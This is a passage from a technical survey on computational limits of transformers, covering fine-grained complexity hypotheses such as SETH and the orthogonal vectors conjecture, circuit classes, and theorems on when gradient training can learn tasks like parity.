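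A reduction meant as evidence that a problem is hard can later yield faster algorithms. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two nodes of a network. The textbook algorithms take about n² and n³ steps, and under two popular hypotheses, no algorithm could lower either exponent by a fixed amount. Researchers had reduced both problems to one about triangles in graphs, as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Then Anthropic's model Claude found a faster algorithm for a version of the triangle problem. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that the same reductions turned it into algorithms for 3SUM and APSP that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n²,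 but any fixed saving in the exponent refutes the hypothesis. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) soon extended the 3SUM result to sums of any odd number of numbers.

The theorem that a single attention layer cannot find three numbers adding up to zero is proved by counting communicated bits. The proof does not use the 3SUM hypothesis, which concerns the same problem, so the theorem would hold even if that hypothesis were false.

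### SETH and the orthogonal vectors problem

The hypotheses relevant to attention concern satisfiability. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with at most k entries, and every entry is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment of the n variables makes at least one entry true in every clause. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. In other words, it is impossible to reduce the exponent n by the same fixed percentage for all clause lengths k. SETH implies ETH.

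The orthogonal vectors problem made SETH important for much easier problems. Given two lists, each with n vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps.

To turn a formula into vectors, split its variables into two halves and write down one vector for each assignment of each half. The vector has a 0 for every clause that this half already satisfies and a 1 for every other clause. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, gives a small example:

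(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁).

Setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 satisfies the last two clauses, so its vector is (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 satisfies only the first clause, so its vector is (0, 1, 1). The two vectors have no 1 in the same position, so the two halves together satisfy the formula. If y₁ = y₂ = 0 instead, the second vector is (1, 1, 0). Both vectors then have a 1 in the first position, so neither half satisfies the first clause.

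A formula with 60 variables gives two lists of 2³⁰ vectors, about a billion each. Comparing all pairs takes 2⁶⁰ steps, no better than trying every assignment. An algorithm for orthogonal vectors that took n^1.9 steps would need only 2⁵⁷. The same 5% reduction in the exponent would hold for every clause length, which would contradict SETH.

The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the orthogonal vectors problem in n^(2−ε) steps for vectors of length c·log n. SETH implies this conjecture, but nobody has proved the converse.

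### Why attention seemed to need quadratic time

An attention layer without one-way masking scores every position against every other, so 100,000 tokens require 10 billion scores. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm can compute the same outputs for n tokens in n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. They did this by reducing the orthogonal vectors problem to computing attention.

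The reduction needs orthogonal pairs to have the highest scores, not the lowest. One way to do this is to replace each entry with two. In the first list, 0 becomes (1, 0) and 1 becomes (0, 1). In the second, 0 becomes (1, 1) and 1 becomes (1, 0). Each original position then adds 1 to the score unless both vectors had a 1 there, so two vectors of original length d score d if they are orthogonal and at most d − 1 otherwise.

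The first list now supplies the queries and the second the keys, with every score multiplied by C = 2 ln n. For each query, a simplified attention layer without normalisation adds up e^(C × score) over all keys. With n = 1,000 and d = 5, e^C is a million, and the sum is at least 10³⁰ for a query that has an orthogonal partner, compared with at most 1,000 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁷ for one that has none. The n sums therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem, so a faster way to compute them would solve it faster. Duman Keles and colleagues also cover normalised attention, computed either exactly or with a bounded relative error. They assume that the length of the vectors grows faster than log n.

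Josh Alman and Zhao Song found in 2023 that the time attention takes depends on the size of the query and key entries. With vectors of length proportional to log n, attention takes almost linear time if all these entries stay well below √(log n). Once they reach that order, it takes roughly quadratic time, assuming SETH. In 2024, Alman and Hantao Yu proved related limits on faster alternatives to attention.

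All these theorems concern the worst case. They do not rule out a method that is fast on the inputs a language model usually receives, or one that allows larger errors.

### The refutation of ETH and SETH

In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released algorithms that refute both hypotheses. Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in about

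2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0.

The fraction shrinks very slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms have base 2, it equals 1 at n = 65,536, where the algorithm saves nothing, and reaches 1/2 only at n = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. ETH and SETH are statements about n growing without limit, so even this slow decrease is enough to refute them, but it gives no reason to expect faster solutions for formulas of practical size.

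As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false. For attention, the consequences that remain credible are mostly those whose proofs rely on the hardness of the orthogonal vectors problem. The theorem of Duman Keles and colleagues is one of these, so anyone can restate it with the orthogonal vectors conjecture in place of SETH without changing the rest of the proof. The same is true of the bound by Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*. Their reduction starts from the problem of finding the largest inner product between two lists of vectors, which is hard if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, as Huang and Chen (2026) recount in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*. Alman and Song start from approximate nearest-neighbour search, whose own hardness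 proof builds on orthogonal vectors, so their bound should also hold under that conjecture.

Bounds for variants of attention that score three or more positions together have weaker support. *Training Tensor Attention Efficiently* (2024) cites a cubic-time bound for one such variant under SETH. That bound no longer has a supporting assumption, and it can regain one only if its proof also works from a version of orthogonal vectors with three lists. *Poly-attention* (2026) derives some of its bounds from the assumption that no algorithm for Max-k-SAT, the task of satisfying as many clauses as possible, is much faster than trying every assignment. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives a much faster algorithm for every fixed k, so those bounds have lost their support too.

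### Does the orthogonal vectors conjecture still stand?

Chukhin described the conjecture as open in November 2026, and no refutation appears to have followed by early December. For vectors of length c·log n, the best known algorithm takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so its exponent approaches 2 as c grows. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list seven well-known problems that had resisted improvement, and their method speeds up five of them, but not orthogonal vectors. The new algorithms for k-SAT do not carry over to orthogonal vectors either, because the reduction turns formulas into vectors, not vectors into formulas.

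However, there is now less reason to believe the conjecture than there was in September 2026. SETH was its main support. For longer vectors, the Hyperclique Hypothesis also supported it. Fischer refuted that hypothesis, which concerned finding groups of fully linked nodes in networks whose links join three or more nodes at once. Williams, in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*, had already suggested a possible way to refute the conjecture itself for vectors of length proportional to log n.

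A related hypothesis about satisfiability remains open. It states that no algorithm solves formulas with n variables and clauses of unlimited length in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of clauses. The new algorithms do not refute it because they need a fixed clause length, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The hypothesis would still imply that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard when the vectors may be longer than a constant multiple of the logarithm of their number, because the split into two lists works for clauses of any length.

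Brunner and colleagues recommend a different replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L. Many bounds that relied on ETH still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent, although *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that complexity theorists disagree about whether an equivalent form of it is reasonable. The hypothesis does not help with attention, because an n^1.9 algorithm for orthogonal vectors would solve satisfiability in 2^(0.95n) steps, which is far too slow to violate it.

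Zhou's replacement assumes that exhaustive search is essentially optimal for a special family of formulas whose clauses grow in length with log n. This is strong enough to imply that orthogonal vectors needs nearly quadratic time when the vectors' length is a power of log n. Zhou applies this result to comparing strings, but the reduction to attention is efficient enough that the same argument should work there. But the assumption dates from 2026, and few people have tried to refute it. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) discusses the case for the assumption and uses ETH and 3SUM to illustrate how limited the evidence for such hypotheses can be.

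Chukhin offers a theorem that needs no unproved assumption. For vectors whose length is a large enough power of log n, every fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve orthogonal vectors. But such circuits cannot even compute parity with polynomially many gates, so the theorem does not rule out a faster algorithm on an ordinary computer.

Huang and Chen give a faster attention algorithm for vectors of any fixed length d. For n tokens, it takes about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is nearly linear for d = 2 or 3, and n^(4/3) for d = 4 or 5. For heads of dimension 128, as in Llama 3.1 70B, the exponent is about 1.97. At 128,000 tokens that saves a factor of 1.4, which factors left out of the step count could easily outweigh. The result is compatible with the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which implies that attention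 needs nearly quadratic time only when d grows with n, however slowly.

### Why TC0 ≠ NC1 is a different kind of assumption

SETH and the 3SUM and APSP conjectures each specify an exact rate at which the running time for a particular problem must grow, so an algorithm with even a slightly lower rate would refute the corresponding conjecture. Refuting TC0 ≠ NC1 would require polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth for an NC1-complete problem, such as tracking five cups as they are shuffled. If such circuits existed, adding layers of majority gates beyond some depth would not let polynomial-size circuits solve any new problems.

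Gasarch's post about the refutations, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), includes a note he wrote two years earlier on why people believed such conjectures. For 3SUM, APSP and ETH, he could list only failed attempts and personal opinion. For P ≠ NP, he found more convincing evidence in the theorem that an efficient algorithm for satisfiability could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Barrington's theorem provides similar evidence for TC0 ≠ NC1, but it is weaker because NC1 is a far smaller class and its collapse would be less surprising. The rest of the case for that separation is largely failed attempts to find the circuits.

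In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified a reason why it is hard to prove that TC0 ≠ NC1. Many proofs of lower bounds on circuits use a property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has, and that an efficient test can detect from a function's table of values. For TC0, such a test would distinguish the functions in the class from random ones. But Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions in TC0 that no efficient test should be able to distinguish from random ones, under cryptographic assumptions of the kind that learning theory also uses. If those assumptions hold, a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 needs another method.

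Known bounds suggest that a proof might be far away. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list as a major open problem whether TC0 contains all of NEXP, a class much larger than NC1 that consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026), they improve on decade-old bounds for circuits with only two layers of threshold gates.

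By another measure, a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 looks close. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, explains that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires to compute parity, with c about 2.41. Proving a bound of this form for some NC1-complete problem, for every c above 1 and all large enough d, would give that separation. If the constant factor is 1, the bound for parity at depth 5 with a million inputs is only about 1.2 million wires.

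The catalogue entry listed TC0 ≠ NC1 as open on August 10, 2026, and apparently no one had proved or refuted it by early December. If the two classes are equal, the theorem about five cups no longer shows that a transformer cannot do the task. Equality alone would not show that a transformer can do it, because not every TC0 circuit is known to have an equivalent transformer.

### Why the proof of VP ≠ VNP does not settle it

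In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers. VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables, and circuit size all grow at most polynomially. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, including the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). If the hidden constant is 1, the bound is n² for n = 256 and n³ for n = 2²⁷, and it eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

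This does not transfer to circuits that work on bits. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, while a logic circuit only has to be right when every input is 0 or 1. For example, x and x² are different polynomials, but they have the same value at 0 and at 1. Logic circuits may therefore have shortcuts that arithmetic circuits lack. The known implication goes in the other direction, and *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) recounts that a strong enough lower bound on logic circuits would imply a version of VP ≠ VNP in which the only constants are 1 and −1.

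Even a version for logic circuits would not show that TC0 and NC1 differ. According to Fortnow, it would state that polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows like (log n)² cannot count the solutions of problems in NP. Those circuits can solve every problem in TC0 and NC1, so the two classes could still be equal.

### Ranking the assumptions

The list below ranks assumptions by how well they have held up and by the importance of the limits on transformers that they support. It omits Hahn's theorem on hard attention and the communication bounds on attention layers because they need no unproved assumption.

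| Rank | Assumption | What depends on it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Fixed-depth transformers fail to track five cups on long inputs; linear chains of thought add power | Open, with no known progress towards refuting it |
| 2 | NC ≠ P | Transformers of logarithmic depth cannot evaluate every circuit | Open, but fewer limits depend on it |
| 3 | Orthogonal vectors conjecture | Attention needs nearly quadratic time in the worst case | Open, but SETH and the Hyperclique Hypothesis no longer support it |
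| 4 | SETH | The published cubic-time bound for tensor attention; formerly the quadratic bounds too | Refuted in October |
| 5 | Hardness of Max-k-SAT | Some bounds for poly-attention | Refuted in November |
| 6 | ETH, 3SUM and APSP hypotheses | Many running-time bounds outside the theory of neural networks | Refuted in October |

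## Whether training finds a solution that exists

Most of the theorems so far concern whether suitable weights exist. Training still has to find them, which a classical result shows is hard even for a network of three neurons. Yet large networks routinely reach a low loss.

### Three neurons

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit can classify a given list of examples correctly. An efficient method for deciding this could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, so none exists unless P = NP.

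Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into training data. The puzzle gives n items and several groups of items, and asks for a red or blue colour for each item such that no group has only one colour. Suppose that the network outputs 1 when neither hidden unit fires. The training data then consist of:

- the string of n zeros, with label 1
- for each item, the string with a single 1 in that item's place, with label 0
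- for each group, the string with 1s in the places of its members, with label 1

Any weights that fit these examples define a colouring in which an item is red if the first hidden unit fires on its string and blue otherwise. No group can be all red. The first unit does not fire on the string of zeros, so its threshold t is at least 0. It fires on each red item, so each red item's weight exceeds t. If a group were all red, the sum of its items' weights would also exceed t, and the unit would wrongly fire on the group. The same argument with the second unit rules out an all-blue group. Conversely, every valid colouring gives weights that fit the examples. The full proof adds a few examples to cover other kinds of output unit.

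With three items and the groups {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, no colouring works, so no weights fit the seven examples. Adding a third hidden unit makes a fit possible. In general, one hidden unit per item is enough to fit any data of this type if every group has at least two items, because unit i can fire exactly when item i appears alone. The theorem covers the smallest network that might fit and data chosen to be difficult, whereas practitioners usually train networks far larger than the data require.

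### Very wide networks

For extremely wide networks, theory can explain why training succeeds. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, initial weights of about size 1, and an output divided by √m, moving one weight by a small amount δ changes the output by about δ/√m. If m is a million and every weight moves by 0.001 in a helpful direction, the output changes by 1,000,000 × 0.001/1,000 = 1. Training can therefore change the output a great deal while changing each weight by about 0.1%.

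Since the weights hardly move, the slopes of the output with respect to them hardly change. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the sum, over all weights, of the slope at input x times the slope at input x′. It measures how much a correction at x′ changes the output at x. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that in the limit of infinite width the kernel no longer depends on the random initial weights and stays constant during training.

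With squared loss and very small steps, the errors on the training examples then follow a linear equation. For two examples with K(x₁, x₁) = K(x₂, x₂) = 2 and K(x₁, x₂) = 1, the sum of the two errors shrinks like e^(−3t) and their difference like e^(−t). By t = 5, both are below 1% of their initial values. As *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) explains, the training loss goes to zero whenever the table of kernel values is positive definite, meaning that every combination of errors shrinks. This condition doesn't depend on the labels, so such a network can fit even random labels.

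The constant kernel is also the theory's main weakness. Simon and colleagues point out that feature learning, though people disagree about its definition, must at least involve some change in how hidden units respond to a given input, and in this limit those responses do not change. This increases the amount of data needed. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, recount that any method with a fixed kernel needs on the order of d^D examples to learn a function of degree D on d bits, even if only a few of the bits matter. For d = 100 and D = 4, that is about 100 million examples.

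This behaviour depends on how the output is scaled as well as on width. If we divide the output by m instead of √m, each weight has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1, and the hidden units do change. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that the choice of scale can put many kinds of model into this "lazy" regime. Convolutional image networks performed worse when they trained them this way, so the regime is unlikely to explain the success of such networks. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also describes networks in the lazy regime as significantly less powerful than fully trained ones. The kernel theory therefore proves that training can reach zero loss, but in a setting that leaves out much of what makes networks useful.

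### The gradient of an unknown parity

The best-understood failure of training is in learning the parity of an unknown subset S of d input bits. The label h_S(x) is +1 if the string x has an even number of ones in the positions in S and −1 if it has an odd number. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the gradient is almost the same for every S.

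The proof first shows that different parities are uncorrelated. Multiplying h_S by h_T cancels the positions that S and T share and leaves the parity of the positions in exactly one of them. That product is +1 on half of all strings and −1 on the other half, so its average is 0.

Let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) its slope with respect to one weight. For the loss ½(p − h_S)², averaged over all strings, the slope is

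E[(p − h_S) · g] = E[p · g] − E[h_S · g],

where E stands for the average. The first term is the same for every S, so only the second, the correlation of h_S with g, depends on the target. The 2^d parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to E[g²]. The average over S is therefore E[g²]/2^d. Adding this up over all the weights gives

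variance of the gradient over targets ≤ G²/2^d,

where G² is the sum of E[g²] over the weights. The architecture matters only through G, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of at most G/2^15, or G/32,768. The learner estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a random error that can be as large as about G/√B. An error that large shrinks to the size of the target-dependent part only when B reaches 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, which is also the number of possible strings.

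| Bits | Signal, relative to G | Batch size at which the noise is as small |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 30 | 0.003% | 1.07 billion |
| 60 | 0.00000009% | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network with more than enough hidden units did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

The result depends on having many candidate subsets. If the learner knows that the secret subset has three of the 30 bits, only 4,060 candidates remain, and the signal can be as large as 1.6% of G. The parity of all the bits is a single function, so the argument gives no bound for that task.

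### Statistical queries

A training run computes gradients at many settings of the weights, so a bound for one setting is not enough. Michael Kearns's statistical query model covers whole runs. In this model, the learner never sees individual examples. It asks for the average of a quantity q(x, y) between −1 and 1, where x is an input and y is its label, and may receive any answer within a tolerance τ of the true average. Gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients fits this model because each slope of the loss is such an average.

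Suppose every query gets the answer that would be correct if the labels were coin flips. By the same Pythagorean argument, this answer is within τ of the truth for all but at most 1/τ² parities. Each query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² parities, so the learner needs at least about 2^d · τ² queries.

With τ = 0.01, that comes to about 107,000 queries for 30 bits and 1.15 × 10¹⁴ for 60 bits. One gradient of a network with a million weights counts as a million queries, so the bound allows success in a single step at 30 bits but requires at least 115 million steps at 60 bits. The errors in this model's answers may also be chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the errors of a random batch are not. Kim and Suzuki make a similar point about a related theorem, which holds only for certain adversarial errors.

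### Tasks that are hard for every efficient method

Other methods learn parity easily. Each labelled string gives an equation about which bits belong to the secret subset, and slightly more than 30 random equations are usually enough to determine 30 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove unknowns, then finds the subset.

This method breaks down when some labels are wrong, because adding equations together accumulates their errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 15 of them is wrong about 48% of the time, nearly as often as a coin flip. Cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from such noisy labels. If that assumption is correct, the difficulty is not limited to gradient-based methods.

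A cleaner example comes from the functions of Naor and Reingold, which threshold networks of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can tell these functions from random ones. An efficient learner that saw examples of such a function and then predicted new values with 51% accuracy would provide such a test, since nobody can predict a truly random function better than chance. So no such learner exists if the assumption holds. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard.

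These conditional theorems cover every efficient training method, which makes them broader than the bounds on gradients. But their hard targets depend on a secret key, so the theorems are not evidence that recognising images or translating text is hard to learn.

### A network built for training

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that is efficiently learnable, if the network is built for the purpose. More precisely, if some algorithm learns a class of yes-or-no functions in polynomial time from random examples, then some network of polynomial size reaches nearly the same accuracy after polynomially many single-example updates. The network's initial weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target.

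With one example per update, the change in the weights can record that example. Other parts of the network then carry out the next steps of the learning algorithm. For parity, the network can in effect perform Gaussian elimination this way. Averaging over a large batch mixes the examples, so the individual examples can no longer be recovered from the update.

Abbe and Sandon show that when gradients are averaged over all inputs and a little random noise is added to each update, every network of polynomial size fails to learn parities of n bits, for all large enough n. After up to 2^(n/10) steps, accuracy is at most 2^(−n/10) above chance. For n = 300, that is about a billion steps and an advantage of at most about one in a billion. For n = 30, the theorem would cover fewer than eight steps.

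Nobody would train a network this way in practice, since one could run the learning algorithm directly. The universality theorem matters because it limits which negative results can be true. For example, the claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity is false unless it restricts the architecture, the initial weights, the batch size or the noise. Abbe and Sandon also prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity under conditions closer to ordinary training, where the steps are small and there is enough noise in the initial weights and the updates.

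### Targets that networks learn in stages

For ordinary networks, successful training depends on the target offering an easy first step. Suppose each of d inputs is +1 or −1, and the target depends on only two of them, z₁ and z₂, which training must find. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ correlates with z₁ but not with z₂, so training finds z₁ first. Once some hidden units respond to z₁, their slopes contain z₁ as a factor, and the gradient includes the average of z₁z₂ × z₁ × z₂. That average is 1, so training can then find z₂. The target z₁z₂ has no such first step because it correlates with neither input alone.

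To find the leap complexity of a target function, we write it as a sum of products and add the products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new variables added in a single step, when we choose the order that makes this number as small as possible. The "staircase" z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1 because each product adds one new variable, while z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4 because it adds all four at once.

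Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks, trained on one new example per update, need about d^max(L−1, 1) updates to learn a target of leap L. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for d = 100 the staircase would take about 100 updates and the single product about a million. Adding a term to a target can make it much faster to learn. The product of eight variables has leap 8 and would take about 10¹⁴ updates, but adding the product of the first four reduces the leap to 4 and the number of updates to about a million.

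In a simulation with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a sum of four products, the longest with 14 variables. The loss fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of variables. The kernel regime does not capture this staged learning. The largest leap is 5, so under the conjecture training would take about 10⁸ updates, whereas a fixed kernel would need on the order of 10²⁸ examples.

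They prove the conjecture only for networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, and a restricted family of targets, under a modified procedure that trains the layers separately. The conjecture also excludes some exceptional choices of coefficients and assumes that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows.

### Parity with the steps supplied

Supplying intermediate steps during training has a similar effect to adding terms to the target. Kim and Suzuki split the parity of k secret bits into a tree of two-bit parities. For k = 32 and 64 input bits, the secret subset is one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. Each of the tree's 31 nodes is the product of two earlier values, chosen from at most 4,371 pairs.

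If training supplies the correct value at every node, the gradient distinguishes a node's two inputs from other pairs. It contains averages, over N examples, of the product of a node's value and the values of two candidate inputs. For the correct pair, the product is always 1. For a wrong pair, the average is about 1/√N in size, or 0.003 for N = 100,000. This is why a single large update is enough in Kim and Suzuki's theorem, which requires N to grow slightly faster than d² and d to be sufficiently large.

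Kim and Suzuki's experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits. A model trained only on final answers learned nothing. A model that had to build on its own earlier steps reduced its error on the steps, but its final answers stayed at chance, because an error in one step spreads to every later step that depends on it. Training succeeded when the model received the correct earlier steps, and also when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable. Kim and Suzuki prove that log₂ k updates are enough with the filter.

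*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) separates learnability from expressivity. It proves that a one-layer transformer can represent the parity of k secret bits among n without writing out any steps, but that learning to do so takes a number of examples exponential in k if training has too little memory to store enough examples and makes only a fixed number of passes through the data. With the steps written out, roughly n examples are enough, because each new bit depends only on the previous one and a single input position, which attention can find. The theorems require k to be between n/log⁵(n/δ) and n/log⁴(n/δ), where δ is a failure probability below 0.1. With natural logarithms, no whole number k lies in that range until n is above about 23,000, so the paper's experiments, at n = 30, illustrate the theorems but don't meet their conditions.

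These results show that the difficulty lies in the training signal and not in the transformer. They do not show how to discover an unknown parity, because someone must already know the secret subset to write down the correct steps. The parity of all the bits involves no secret, and the steps can even come from another task, *even pairs*, which is to decide whether the first and last symbols of a string are the same. According to *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), a one-layer transformer trained on even pairs can compute parity without further training when applied repeatedly to its own output.

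### Sensitivity and sharp minima

The gradient argument does not cover the parity of all the bits, so that case needs a different explanation. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give one based on average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all strings. For 25 bits, the average sensitivity is 25 for parity, about 4 for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

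Hahn's result for soft attention implies that flipping one bit of a long string can change a transformer's output substantially only if the transformer has large weights or strong magnification by layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin prove that a combined measure of weight size and magnification must grow at least in proportion to s/√(n log n), where n is the string's length and s is the function's average sensitivity. For parity, s = n, so this lower bound rises about sevenfold between 100 and 10,000 bits. For majority, s is proportional to √n, so the bound does not grow.

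Strong magnification also increases the effect of small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output after a small random change to all the weights. For long strings, a transformer that computes a yes-or-no function exactly has a sharpness of at least about s/n. This bound goes to 0 for majority, but for parity it is 1, which is the sharpness if every output of +1 or −1 collapses to 0. The parity result fits Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer for parity, where a small change to one weight greatly increased the loss. If training tends to end in flat regions of the loss, as some evidence suggests, it will tend to miss such solutions.

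Writing out the steps of the parity computation removes the problem, because each step depends on only two bits and so has bounded sensitivity. In experiments, sharpness rose with input length when transformers computed parity directly, but stayed low up to about 300 bits when they wrote out the steps.

The theorem implies that, for any size of disturbance, a transformer that computes parity fails on long enough strings, but it does not specify how long. Some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers did learn parity on 25-bit strings, and their sharpness rose suddenly as the loss fell. The proof also covers only encoders, and it describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes.

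### The globality barrier

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called globality for a single task with its own distribution of inputs. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, give noticeable information about the answer.

The main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links of a graph with 2n nodes, which form either one ring of 2n nodes or two rings of n, and the task is to determine whether two given nodes are connected. Any n − 1 links are too few to close a ring and look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. Small GPT-2-style models needed much more training as n grew, with the amount rising rapidly, and one with 10 million weights did not learn the task within 100,000 updates when n was 7 or more.

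Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task if and only if the task's globality stays bounded as inputs grow. They prove only one direction, and only for a variant of the task with three rings and gradients averaged over all inputs. With suitable weights, a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide connectivity, so the barrier concerns training.

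A companion theorem for the same variant shows that unsupervised written steps do not help. Supervised steps help because, if the model learns to write the path it follows around the ring, each step has a globality of at most 3.

The parity of all n bits is easy as measured by globality but hard as measured by sensitivity, so neither measure fully predicts which tasks a transformer will learn. Parity has the lowest possible globality, because counting the ones gives the answer, and the highest possible sensitivity. The two theories do not contradict each other, because they apply to different settings. Hahn and Rofin study a transformer of fixed size that must be right on longer and longer strings, while the conjecture allows the network to grow with the input and requires only accuracy slightly above chance.

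### From C-RASP programs to sample sizes

Most results in this section are about what training cannot do. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, July 2026) instead turns positive results about expressivity into bounds on the number of examples needed to learn a task. If a short C-RASP program solves a task, a small transformer does too, and a larger transformer can contain the small one. Only some of the larger transformer's weights need particular values for this.

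Their learner is "guess and check". It draws all the weights at random, each from Q possible values, and repeats until a network classifies every training example correctly. If M weights need particular values, a random draw solves the task with probability at least Q^(−M). A network that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs survives N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Once N is well above (M log Q)/ε, nearly every network that survives is a good one. The exact condition is

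N ≥ (M log Q + 3 log(2/δ))/ε,

where δ is the probability of failure. For a fixed program, M grows in proportion to the number of layers times the width. Counting all the weights would give the number of layers times the width squared.

The program for correctly nested brackets has 7 operations and 9 variables. For a transformer with 7 layers of width 64, M is at least 43,530. With 16-bit weights, an error of 1% and δ = 0.1, the bound requires about 48 million examples. There are only 33.5 million strings of up to 24 brackets, so the guarantee improves on a complete list of answers only for longer strings.

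There is a larger gap in computation, because the guaranteed chance of success per draw is so small that guess and check could need more than 10^200,000 attempts. The theorem bounds how much data a learner needs but not how much computation, and gradient descent may behave quite differently from guess and check. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call their bounds preliminary, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) warns against treating guess and check as a full model of learning.

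## What training performance proves about new examples

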